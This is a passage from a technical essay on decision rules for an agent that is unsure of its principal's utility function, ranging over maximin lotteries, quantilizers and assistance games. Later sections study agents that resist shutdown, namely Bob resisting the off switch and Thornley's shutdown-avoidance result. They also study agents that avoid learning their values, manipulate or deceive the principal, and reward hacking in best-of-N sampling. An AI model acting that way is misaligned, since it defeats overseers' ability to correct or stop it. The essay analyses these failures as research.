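\text{maximise}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_\pi \lambda(\pi)\,U_i(\pi)\ge v\quad\text{for every candidate } i,\\
& \textstyle\sum_\pi\lambda(\pi)=1,\qquad \lambda(\pi)\ge 0\quad\text{for every policy } \pi.
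\end{aligned}$$

For minimax regret he minimises a number $r$ instead, and the constraint for candidate $i$ becomes $\max_\pi U_i(\pi)-U_i(\lambda)\le r$.

This is again a zero-sum game, but the imaginary opponent is more hostile than Carl. Carl only tried to finish ahead. This opponent knows which lottery Bob uses, though not how the draw will turn out, and gives Ann whichever tastes suit that lottery least. By the minimax theorem,

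$$\max_\lambda\min_i U_i(\lambda)=\min_w\max_\pi\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi),$$

where $w$ ranges over all possible priors. The right-hand side describes the least favourable prior, the one under which even the best policy achieves little. In the fruit shop it gives each fruit 1/3, since under any other prior Bob could expect more than 10/3 by buying the likeliest fruit. A maximin lottery therefore also maximises expected utility for an agent with the least favourable prior. But such an agent could just as well buy apples for certain, because the fruits are tied. Bob has to mix them, or the opponent would make Ann a lover of bananas.

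The drawback of ignoring the prior is that a nearly impossible candidate counts as much as a nearly certain one. Suppose the kiwi candidate from the previous section is added to the other three, and that it values ten kiwis at 10 and all other purchases at 0, while the others value a stay in hospital at −1,000. Both worst-case rules then buy kiwis with probability 0.33%, more than three times as often as random dictatorship, and the guaranteed expected utility falls from 3.33 to 0.03. These results would be the same if the kiwi candidate had a probability of one in a billion. A sensible compromise is to take the worst case only over priors fairly close to Bob's own, which leaves such a candidate with almost no influence.

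### What each rule compares

Both rules need the candidates' utilities to be comparable, maximin in their levels and minimax regret in their losses. If we add 10 to the apple function, so that apples are worth 20 and bananas 10, the apple candidate can never be the worst off, and maximin assigns equal probability to bananas and oranges and none to apples. Under minimax regret, the added constant cancels when we calculate losses, so all three fruits remain equally likely.

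Changing the unit of one candidate utility function affects maximin and minimax regret in opposite directions. If we multiply the apple function by 100, the agent buys apples only 0.5% of the time under maximin, because that is enough to give the apple function an expected utility of 5. Under minimax regret it buys them 99% of the time, because the apple function now has by far the largest possible regret.

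If every candidate's best policy has the same utility, as in the original shop, regret is that number minus the utility and the two rules coincide. Otherwise they can differ a good deal. In the flooded mineshafts from the previous section, measured in giraffe lives, the regrets are as follows:

| Action | Regret on Singer's view | Regret on Kagan's view | Lowest value on either view |
|---|---|---|---|
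| Save the giraffes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Under maximin, the agent saves the giraffes for certain. Under minimax regret, it blocks neither shaft with probability 5/7 and saves the canaries with probability 2/7, which limits its expected regret to 2.9 on both views. It never saves the giraffes, but if the canaries could not be saved, it would save the giraffes with probability 1/4, because the best outcome on Singer's view would then be worth 16 instead of 20. Maximin is less sensitive to which options are available, since an extra option can change the choice only if maximin gives that option some probability.

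### Before the draw and after it

The equal draw guarantees its 10/3 only in expectation. By the time Bob leaves the shop he is carrying ten pieces of one fruit, probably one that Ann doesn't like. If he applied the worst-case test to what he is carrying, every result of the draw would score 0. Whether the draw protects Ann depends on which comes first, the average over the draw or the worst case over her tastes:

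$$\underbrace{\min_i\sum_\pi\lambda(\pi)\,U_i(\pi)}_{\text{equal draw: }10/3}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_\pi\lambda(\pi)\min_iU_i(\pi)}_{\text{equal draw: }0}.$$

The second expression is an average over policies, so a lottery cannot do better than the best policy in it, and Bob should buy the basket. In the game, the opponent chooses Ann's tastes before the draw under the first expression and after seeing the result of the draw under the second.

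The argument among economists over whether randomising guards against the worst case began in 1961, when Howard Raiffa replied to Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with urns. Many people dislike betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Raiffa pointed out that they can choose the colour by tossing a coin, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The counterargument is that once the coin has landed, they hold a bet on one colour and know no more about the urn than before. Formal theories of caution differ in the same way, because the coin is a hedge in theories where the unknown is settled before the toss but can be worthless in theories where the toss comes first.

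Raiffa's argument holds in Ann's case. Her tastes were fixed long before Bob entered the shop, and the draw can't change them. Her chance of getting her favourite fruit is one third whichever candidate utility function is hers, even if the prior is badly wrong. A disappointing result is no reason to prefer the basket, since the draw is better by her own utilities. But if the prior is right, buying apples outright gives her the same one-in-three chance. The draw therefore protects her only against an error in the prior, and only until it is made.

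A robot that reapplies maximin after each draw can lose almost everything to fees. Suppose the shop lets Bob swap his fruit for a new random draw, at a fee of one piece. He holds ten bananas, which have a utility of 0 under the worst candidate utility function, while a new draw of nine pieces has an expected utility of 3 under every candidate. So he swaps, and for the same reason he keeps swapping until he has one piece left. To avoid this, as with the money pump, he has to commit to a policy at the start and accept the first result.

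Repetition largely removes the difference between the two orders. If Bob makes a new draw every day for a year, Ann gets her favourite fruit on about 122 days, give or take 9, and almost certainly gets more fruit she likes than she would from a daily basket. Even without a coin, buying apples, bananas and oranges in turn gives her what she likes on at least 121 days. Bob shouldn't make one draw in January and follow it until December, because the whole year would then depend on that draw. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) contains a general version of this remedy, which turns any lottery over complete policies, drawn once at the start, into a policy that randomises as it goes along and has the same expected value. The advice reverses for the kiwis, where drawing a single candidate for the year kept the chance of any poisoning low.

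An irreversible choice has no later draws to balance it. If Bob is planting trees in Ann's garden, the equal draw has the same guaranteed expectation as in the shop, but there is a two-in-three chance that she will have the wrong tree for decades. The draw may still be right, but only if the utilities already reflect how bad a lasting mistake would be, and a robot's guesses about that are probably among its least reliable. A safer rule would exclude any policy that falls below some floor under any candidate utility function, then randomise over the rest. With a floor of 1, only the basket remains.

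### Learning to drive from a bad driver

Worst-case lotteries have long been used in apprenticeship learning, where an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well. The agent knows which features of a situation may matter, such as speed and collisions, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's totals for each feature, so its performance was close to the expert's, whether that was good or bad.

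Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), let an opponent choose the weights instead. Write $\mu(\psi)$ for the expected feature totals of a mixed policy $\psi$ and $\mu_E$ for the expert's. The agent solves

$$\max_\psi\ \min_w\ \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,\big],$$

where the weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The value can't be negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's. The linear program has far too many unknowns to solve directly, so they use multiplicative weights:

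1. Start with equal weights on the features.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary planning problem.
3. Reduce the weight of each feature according to how well that policy does on it compared with the expert.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then draw one of the computed policies at random and follow it throughout.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee on its own, much as one of Bob's three fruits is always the right one, but the agent can't tell which policy it is.

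They tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road:

| Teacher | Teacher's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Game-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 0.5 collisions |
| Bad expert | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second | The same | Medium speed, none of either |
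| No expert | – | – | Medium speed, none of either |

The improvement comes from assuming non-negative weights, which means the designers already know that speed is good and collisions are bad. If they are unsure about a feature, they can include both it and its negative, but if they do this for every feature, the value of the game becomes zero and the agent goes back to imitating the expert. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) finds approximate maximin policies in a related way, by averaging the policies from repeated play over a set of possible reward weights.

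Minimax regret can also help an agent choose which questions to ask its user. In 2009 Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier computed the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all reward functions that fitted a user's answers so far, then chose questions that would reduce this regret. An agent using this method can stop asking when the maximum regret is small, even if much about the user's reward function is still uncertain.

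More recent work applies regret to training. An agent may learn a proxy goal that produces the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training environments but quite different behaviour later. Failures in a few rare environments barely change the average reward, but they do raise the maximum regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such an agent can come close to the maximum average reward in training, but not to the minimax expected regret. In grid-world tests, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised environments, though they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy. The opponent in this setting chooses the environment rather than the utility function.

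*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the worst case to decide which of a language model's responses to label. Developers often train such a model on an automatic judge's scores and correct the judge with a limited number of trustworthy labels. The paper bounds the resulting regret by two quantities: the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled responses, and a coverage factor, which is large if training favours responses that were rarely sampled for labelling. Since nobody knows the true reward, the method samples responses for labelling to keep the coverage factor low for every reward in a chosen class.

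### Lotteries that everyone accepts

When several people have a stake in the decision, maximin has to say who is worst off, and that requires comparing their utilities. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, avoid the comparison by giving each stakeholder $i$ a personal minimum $\tau_i$. A lottery is acceptable if $U_i(\lambda)\ge\tau_i$ for everyone. Rescaling one person's utilities rescales that person's minimum too, so the set of acceptable lotteries stays the same. In their example no single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders:

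| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The algorithm has no access to these numbers. It proposes lotteries, and stakeholders answer only yes or no. To learn what one stakeholder accepts, it takes an option they reject and one they accept, and searches for the mixture of the two at which their answer changes. A few such mixtures determine the whole boundary between the lotteries they accept and those they reject. The algorithm runs this search only when a stakeholder rejects the current proposal, so some stakeholders may never have to answer these detailed questions.

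Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, describe a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. Neither version alone satisfies both a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital that allows 9% refusals. Sending two thirds of conversations at random to the strict version satisfies both, with rates of 0.47% and 8.7%. Because the requirements concern averages over a great many conversations, the actual rates after the draws should be close to the expected ones. This no longer holds if users can tell which version they have reached, because someone looking for a harmful reply could start new conversations until the lenient version answers, and would then face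 the 1% rate. Teh and Goldberg acknowledge that the model also leaves out stakeholders who care about variance as well as averages.

If a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, the strict version must handle at least 87.5% of conversations, but the hospital accepts at most 70%. No lottery satisfies everyone, so the paper's goal is to find the one that the fewest stakeholders reject. It proves that finding a lottery very close to the best one is computationally hard in general, but that an exact method is practical when the number of versions is small and fixed.

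Randomness also helps when a developer has thousands of stakeholders and can't question them all. A deterministic method that questions 100 of 500 stakeholders may choose a lottery that the other 400 all reject, even when some lottery would have suited everybody. This can happen because the opponent can place the stakeholders who are hard to satisfy among those 400. In simulations where the developer picked the 100 at random, the chosen lottery had only about eight more rejections than the optimum.

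Counting rejections ignores how far a lottery falls short of being acceptable. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), Teh and Goldberg measure a lottery's distance from each person's acceptance boundary. They measure it in probabilities because shortfalls in different people's utilities have no common unit. In one simulated population, minimising the average distance gave an average of 0.047 and a maximum of 0.391. Minimising the maximum distance instead reduced the maximum to 0.225 but raised the average to 0.066. They add that a safety requirement that must hold without exception should be a constraint on the lotteries rather than another factor to trade off.

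Bob could treat the candidate utility functions as stakeholders in the same way. If the minimum expected utility is 3 for each function, the equal draw is acceptable, but if it is 4, nothing is. Real stakeholders can state their own minimums, but here Bob would have to set them himself, perhaps at what Ann gets without his help.

### Quantilizers

All these rules need a list of candidate utility functions, which may not include the true one. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for an agent whose single utility function may leave something out. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a trusted base distribution $D$, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected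 utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than taking the best action it can find.

The draw limits the damage from anything the utility function omits. Inside the top fraction, each action's probability rises from $D(a)$ to $D(a)/q$. Outside it the probability falls to zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever is left over. So if $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. For any hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$,

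$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected hidden loss is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. Suppose Bob counts only pieces of fruit, and one stall offers 50 pieces for the price of ten because they are spoiled. Eating them would lower Ann's utility by 200 units. A maximiser buys them every time. If one neighbour in a thousand makes this mistake and Bob draws from the best tenth of the neighbours' purchases, he makes it one time in a hundred, for an expected loss of 2 units.

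The quantilizer is also a maximin rule. The opponent can choose any hidden cost whose expected value under $D$ is at most $k$. If Bob uses a distribution $S$, the opponent puts the whole cost on the action whose probability Bob has raised by the largest factor compared with $D$. If that factor is $1/q$, Bob's expected loss is $k/q$. Among all distributions that raise no probability by more than this factor, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, so it has the best guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof and notes that when there is a continuum of actions, each with probability zero under $D$, the possible loss from deterministically picking any single one is unlimited.

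The same inequality limits the benefits. If only one in a million base actions would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ finds a cure at most one time in 100,000. Lowering $q$ to one in a million removes that limit but also raises the bound on hidden costs to a million times the base level.

The bound can weaken quickly over a sequence of choices. If Bob draws from the best tenth separately on each of ten days, some sequences of purchases become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, which matters if the harm comes from a combination of purchases. If the harm instead adds up from day to day, its expected total is still at most ten times that under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions under a similar assumption and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

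A quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out is bad, or at least can't be very good. Suppose the neighbours' purchases have large hidden benefits outside the top tenth and equally large hidden harms inside it. The two cancel under $D$, but the quantilizer gets only the harms. Carey shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either plain maximising or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on demonstrations by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't often commit them.

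### Tests with games and language models

Carey compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with agents trained to maximise a flawed score, in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Human demonstrations | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, scored on distance to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
| Hopper, scored on leaning forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
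| Video Pinball, scored on game points | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned by imitating only the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed measure. They beat the maximiser in all three environments, but they clearly beat ordinary imitation only in Hopper, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. In theory, the best result should have come in Video Pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied. The learning may explain part of this mismatch, since the guarantee is for exact draws from $Q$, which the agents only approximated. Still, the results are modest support for the claim that a quantilizer improves on the demonstrators it imitates.

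*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that sees a false reward in some states. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. If there are 100 such states, five of them are corrupt and $\delta=0.9$, its long-run average true reward is at least $0.9\times 0.95=0.855$. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward might settle in a corrupt state and receive no true reward.

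The idea has a more practical use in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ responses and a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, selects the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ helps at first, but eventually the selected response tends to be one whose score is too high by mistake. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes this problem to errors on responses that the language model rarely writes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism about the scores as a remedy.

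Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose what is in substance a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. It samples $N$ responses and returns one at random from the $N/M$ that a reward model ranks highest, for example one of the best 100 out of 1,000. They measure quality by the win rate, the probability of beating a fresh response from the same model. If the reward model ranked every pair correctly, a random response from the top $1/M$ would win with probability $1-1/(2M)$, or 95% for $M=10$. If it misranks 1% of random pairs, the selection can multiply this error by at most $M$, for the same reason that it multiplied hidden costs by at most that factor. With $M=10$ the error is at most 10%, so the true win rate is at least 85%, however large $N$ is. Choosing the single best of 1,000 responses can multiply the error by up to 1,000,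 so the same argument gives no guarantee in that case.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, hedge more gradually. One of their methods draws a response with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for that response. The scores have no effect at $\lambda=0$, and a very large $\lambda$ selects the top-scoring response. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter, which makes the best setting fairly easy to search for. But the search requires examples with both the reward model's score and the true reward, and a worst-case rule is most useful when no such examples are available.

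Sriraman and Block's method also requires choosing $M$. They show that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ achieves nearly the best possible win rate, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where performance doesn't have to be maintained as $N$ grows.

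## Learning what the principal wants, manipulation and shutdown

So far Bob has had to rely on his prior, because he could not ask Ann anything. Suppose he can now ask which fruit she likes and buy ten of it. This plan is worth 10 under every candidate utility function. It beats the basket under all of them, and buying one kind of fruit without asking never does better. The plan is therefore the Condorcet winner, so Bob follows it.

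### Looking at a free signal

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* proves a general version of this. Ann has a switch, and if her utility function is $u_i$ she turns it on with probability $q_i$. Bob can look at the switch for free. By Bayes' rule, his probabilities after looking are

$$p_i^{\text{on}}=\frac{p_iq_i}{P},\qquad p_i^{\text{off}}=\frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{1-P},\qquad P=\sum_i p_iq_i.$$

Let $\alpha$ be a maximal lottery for the "on" probabilities and $\beta$ one for the "off" probabilities. The theorem is that it is optimal in the whole game to look at the switch, then use $\alpha$ if it is on and $\beta$ if it is off.

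The proof uses $m_i(\lambda,\kappa)$, which is the probability that $\lambda$ turns out better than $\kappa$ according to $u_i$, minus the probability that it turns out worse.

1. Carl may look too, so his plan consists of a lottery $\kappa_{\text{on}}$ and a lottery $\kappa_{\text{off}}$. If he doesn't look, the two are the same.
2. Bob's expected margin against this plan is $\sum_i p_i\big[q_i\,m_i(\alpha,\kappa_{\text{on}})+(1-q_i)\,m_i(\beta,\kappa_{\text{off}})\big]$.
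3. Grouping the terms by the position of the switch turns this into

$$P\sum_i p_i^{\text{on}}\,m_i(\alpha,\kappa_{\text{on}})+(1-P)\sum_i p_i^{\text{off}}\,m_i(\beta,\kappa_{\text{off}}).$$

4. Neither sum can be negative, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are maximal for the probabilities that appear in them. So no plan of Carl's beats Bob's.

This is the calculation behind population consistency, except that Bob may now use a different lottery in each case. It requires the switch to be in the same position for both robots. If the switch could by chance be in a different position in Carl's world, step 3 would no longer separate the two cases.

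Looking must also carry no penalty under any candidate utility function, because even a slight one can stop the agent from looking. Suppose Bob is 60% sure that Ann likes apples and not bananas, and a question would annoy her very slightly. Buying apples without asking is then better in 60% of cases, by the amount of the annoyance, so Bob doesn't ask, even though asking would have raised the expected number of pieces she likes from 6 to 10. The post warns that a robot that thinks Ann probably hates talking or being watched would struggle to learn anything.

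The theorem also does not guarantee that Ann gains from what Bob learns. Suppose there is a 55% probability that she likes apples much better than bananas (10 against 0) and a 45% probability that she likes bananas slightly better (1 against 0). Without a signal, Bob buys apples, for an expected utility of 5.5 if the scales are comparable. Now suppose a free signal raises the probability that she prefers apples to 90% three times in ten and lowers it to 40% otherwise. Bob looks at the signal and buys bananas in the second case, and Ann's expected utility falls to 3.1. An agent that maximised expected utility would buy apples either way, so looking would not reduce Ann's expected utility.

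### Cake or death

Bob's rule violates the independence axiom with respect to Ann's utility, and rules that violate this axiom can lead an agent to refuse free information, even about its goal. Some agents designed to learn values also prefer not to learn them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this problem motivated value selection, because the agent's current values influence which values it later acquires.

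The standard example is "cake or death", named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives probability 1/2 to a utility function that counts cakes and 1/2 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility function is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent judges both results by its current uncertain values, which make the cake worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5. Asking is then worth the average, 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. *Cake, or death!* explains that the mistake is to judge future actions by values the agent will no longer have. If each action is judged by the utility function that the answer reveals, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is more than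 1.5.

Correcting this mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, which the agent still values at 1.5, so it does not ask. A child who takes a cookie without asking, knowing their mother would forbid it, reasons in the same way. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability of any candidate utility function. An agent that knows what the answer would be must then already believe it.

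The hardest version combines uncertainty about values with uncertainty about facts. In *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, the agent can try to make one cake or cause one death. One of the tasks always succeeds and the other succeeds 10% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which. Choosing at random gives it an expected utility of 0.275. It then overhears that the moral task is the hard one. It still gives each utility function probability 1/2, so the conservation rule is satisfied, but it can now never expect more than 0.1. It would rather not have heard this, and might even want to silence the speaker. Armstrong therefore extends the rule to probabilities conditional on any fact.

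Commenters on the post doubted that a Bayesian agent would react like this, since the possibility of bad news is not a reason to avoid finding out. The reply was that an agent whose values change by some separate procedure isn't Bayesian about those values unless someone designs it to be.

In the simple version, Bob asks because asking never leads to a worse result than acting at once. He would still ask if he could cause 300 deaths. He can't have the cookie problem either, because his probabilities after looking at the switch always average out to his prior, so if he is sure of the answer, he has nothing left to learn. In the hardest version, the news doesn't hurt Bob, because Carl faces the same hard task, and it may even help him. If Bob later learns that cake is the hard task, he knows that cake is right and attempts it. A rival who missed the news would probably choose the easy task,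 so Bob does better one time in ten and never does worse.

Maximal lotteries are only part of the reason Bob avoids these traps. He also relies on having one prior that covers both Ann's utility function and the evidence about it, and an agent that maximised expected utility with the same prior would ask too. The theorem shows that switching to maximal lotteries preserves this advantage, though the annoyance example shows that it becomes more fragile.

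Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to learning. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, it receives a constant that offsets any expected gain or loss, so it has no incentive to encourage or prevent the change. But it also has no incentive to learn, and it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

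Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behaviour, assuming they behave optimally or nearly so. The robot only observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between the human and the robot, usually abbreviated CIRL, which became the standard assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, so both benefit when the robot learns what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

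In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if they did that here, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The best human strategy therefore differs from what an expert would do alone, and the best robot strategy accounts for this.

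The forum post objects that CIRL assumes the human plays the optimal strategy and can see through any manipulation. This fairly describes the optimal pair of strategies in the 2016 paper, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves called it "clearly infeasible" to program both players. But it does not describe the approach as a whole. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the probability of each human action depend on how valuable the actions are to the human, given how the robot will respond. The human can therefore make mistakes, as long as the robot knows how likely each mistake is.

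Later work further relaxes the assumption that the human acts perfectly. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant against a fixed model of how people build houses in the game Minecraft, and the human models that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of human play. In simulation, a human model completed 71% of a house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 when assisted. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the two players learn separately over many rounds instead of starting from an agreed pair of strategies. Their algorithms approach about 63% of the best possible joint reward, though the human still has to follow a suitable learning algorithm. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

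The post correctly claims that its approach doesn't need to assume an optimal human, but the probabilities $q_i$ are also a model of the human, which the post leaves for someone else to supply. A clearer difference is that once a CIRL robot can learn no more, it maximises the average reward, which requires a common scale that Bob does not need.

Both approaches assume that Ann has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function she has, but not doubt about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be compared, no candidate in Bob's prior is correct.

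### Changing what Ann wants

Bob, the robot that is supposed to satisfy Ann, could make his job easier by changing her tastes. The post's proposal removes this incentive by scoring every outcome with the utility function Ann had when the episode began. If she liked apples then, Bob gains nothing by persuading her to like bananas, unless she already wanted to acquire a taste for them. Bob also has a reason to avoid changing her tastes by accident, since that would destroy his evidence about the original ones. CIRL achieves something similar by assuming that the reward parameters never change.

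Bob doesn't benefit from rigging her answers either, provided he understands the effect of his own questions. Armstrong lists ways an agent might get the answer it wants, such as asking leading questions or asking when people are tired. Suppose a leading question makes Ann say "apples" 95% of the time if she likes them and 90% of the time if she doesn't. Hearing "apples" then raises Bob's probability that she likes them only from 33.3% to 34.5%.

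But these protections are incomplete. Once Bob knows Monday's utility function, her tastes matter to him only to the extent that the function assigns value to keeping them. He may also deceive her whenever doing so serves Monday's wishes.

The drawback is that Bob also ignores ordinary changes of mind. If Ann gets tired of apples on Wednesday, he keeps buying them until the episode ends. The post suggests episodes of a few days at most, so that her wishes have little time to drift. But if Monday's utility function also covers next month, Bob has a reason to stop Ann's tastes from changing, because next week's robot will serve the new ones. If he counts only what happens before Friday, he has no reason to do that, but he also has no reason to leave her any money for the weekend. Short episodes also leave less time for repeated gambles to average out, and this averaging brings Bob's choices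 closer to maximising expected utility.

### The off switch

According to the post, Bob, the robot, would treat an attempt to switch him off as evidence, since Ann may have noticed that he is doing harm, in which case stopping is best for her. But he may also conclude that she is mistaken. For example, Ann can't find her purse and thinks Bob stole it, while Bob believes it fell under the couch. He therefore resists being switched off and helps her look, which is fine if he is right about the purse.

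Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot has a reason to leave the decision to a human. The robot can act at once, which has an unknown utility $U$ for the human, switch itself off, which has utility 0, or announce its plan and wait. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the plan exactly when it is good, so waiting is worth

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E[U],0).$$

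The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without waiting. If a purchase has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, buying it at once is worth 4 in expectation and waiting is worth 8. If the robot is certain about $U$, waiting has no advantage, and the robot defers only if the human never makes a mistake.

With fallible humans, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car with a toddler on board, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the plan, the advantage of waiting is

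$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the true utility. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

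Maximal lotteries give a simpler condition, and a more worrying one. Let $d$ be the probability that Bob's plan is harmful and $e$ the probability that Ann makes the wrong decision about it. Waiting does better than acting when the plan is harmful and Ann stops it, and worse when the plan is good and she stops it by mistake. The margin of waiting over acting is

$$d(1-e)-(1-d)e=d-e.$$

Bob therefore acts without waiting whenever Ann's error rate is higher than the chance of harm, however serious the harm would be. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 99% and −10,000 with probability 1%, and Ann is wrong 2% of the time. The expected utility of acting at once is about −90, and that of waiting is about 8, yet Bob acts at once. If Ann then reaches for the switch, the probability of disaster rises to 33%. A robot that maximised expected utility would stop, but Bob carries on because Ann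 is probably mistaken. The example works equally well if the doubt is about a fact, such as whether some fruit is poisoned, so the units of utility do not explain his behaviour.

The basic result of the off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true of the purse. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two versions of an operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows only whether the code it has is written for the old version or the new one:

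| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code on the new version and stop it on the old one, which gives an average of 1. The assistant does better by running old code immediately and waiting only with new code, which gives an average of 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the best assistant sometimes doesn't defer. Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer even less, unless the person then knows everything the assistant knows.

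Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave the whole decision to the human. This suggests a better response to the missing purse, which is for Bob to tell Ann where he thinks it is and leave the switch alone. But he will do so only if he loses nothing by telling her and expects her to judge the information well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch so that it can find out more and decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Beyond this game, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give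 something up to do so.

### Whose beliefs should count

Comparing the policies' expected utilities instead of their outcomes would stop Bob from being reckless, but the probabilities have to come from someone's beliefs. According to the post, Bob can improve his score by deluding himself that his plan is good if the beliefs are his own, or by deceiving Ann if they are hers.

Both problems arise only if the beliefs can change before anyone calculates the score. The post already fixes the utility function at the start of the episode, and beliefs can be fixed then too. Bob then evaluates each policy by the probabilities he has on Monday morning, including the probability that he will later fool himself, so a delusion on Tuesday gains him nothing. Fixing Ann's beliefs likewise removes the reason to deceive her. We still have to choose between his beliefs and hers, which matters when they disagree.

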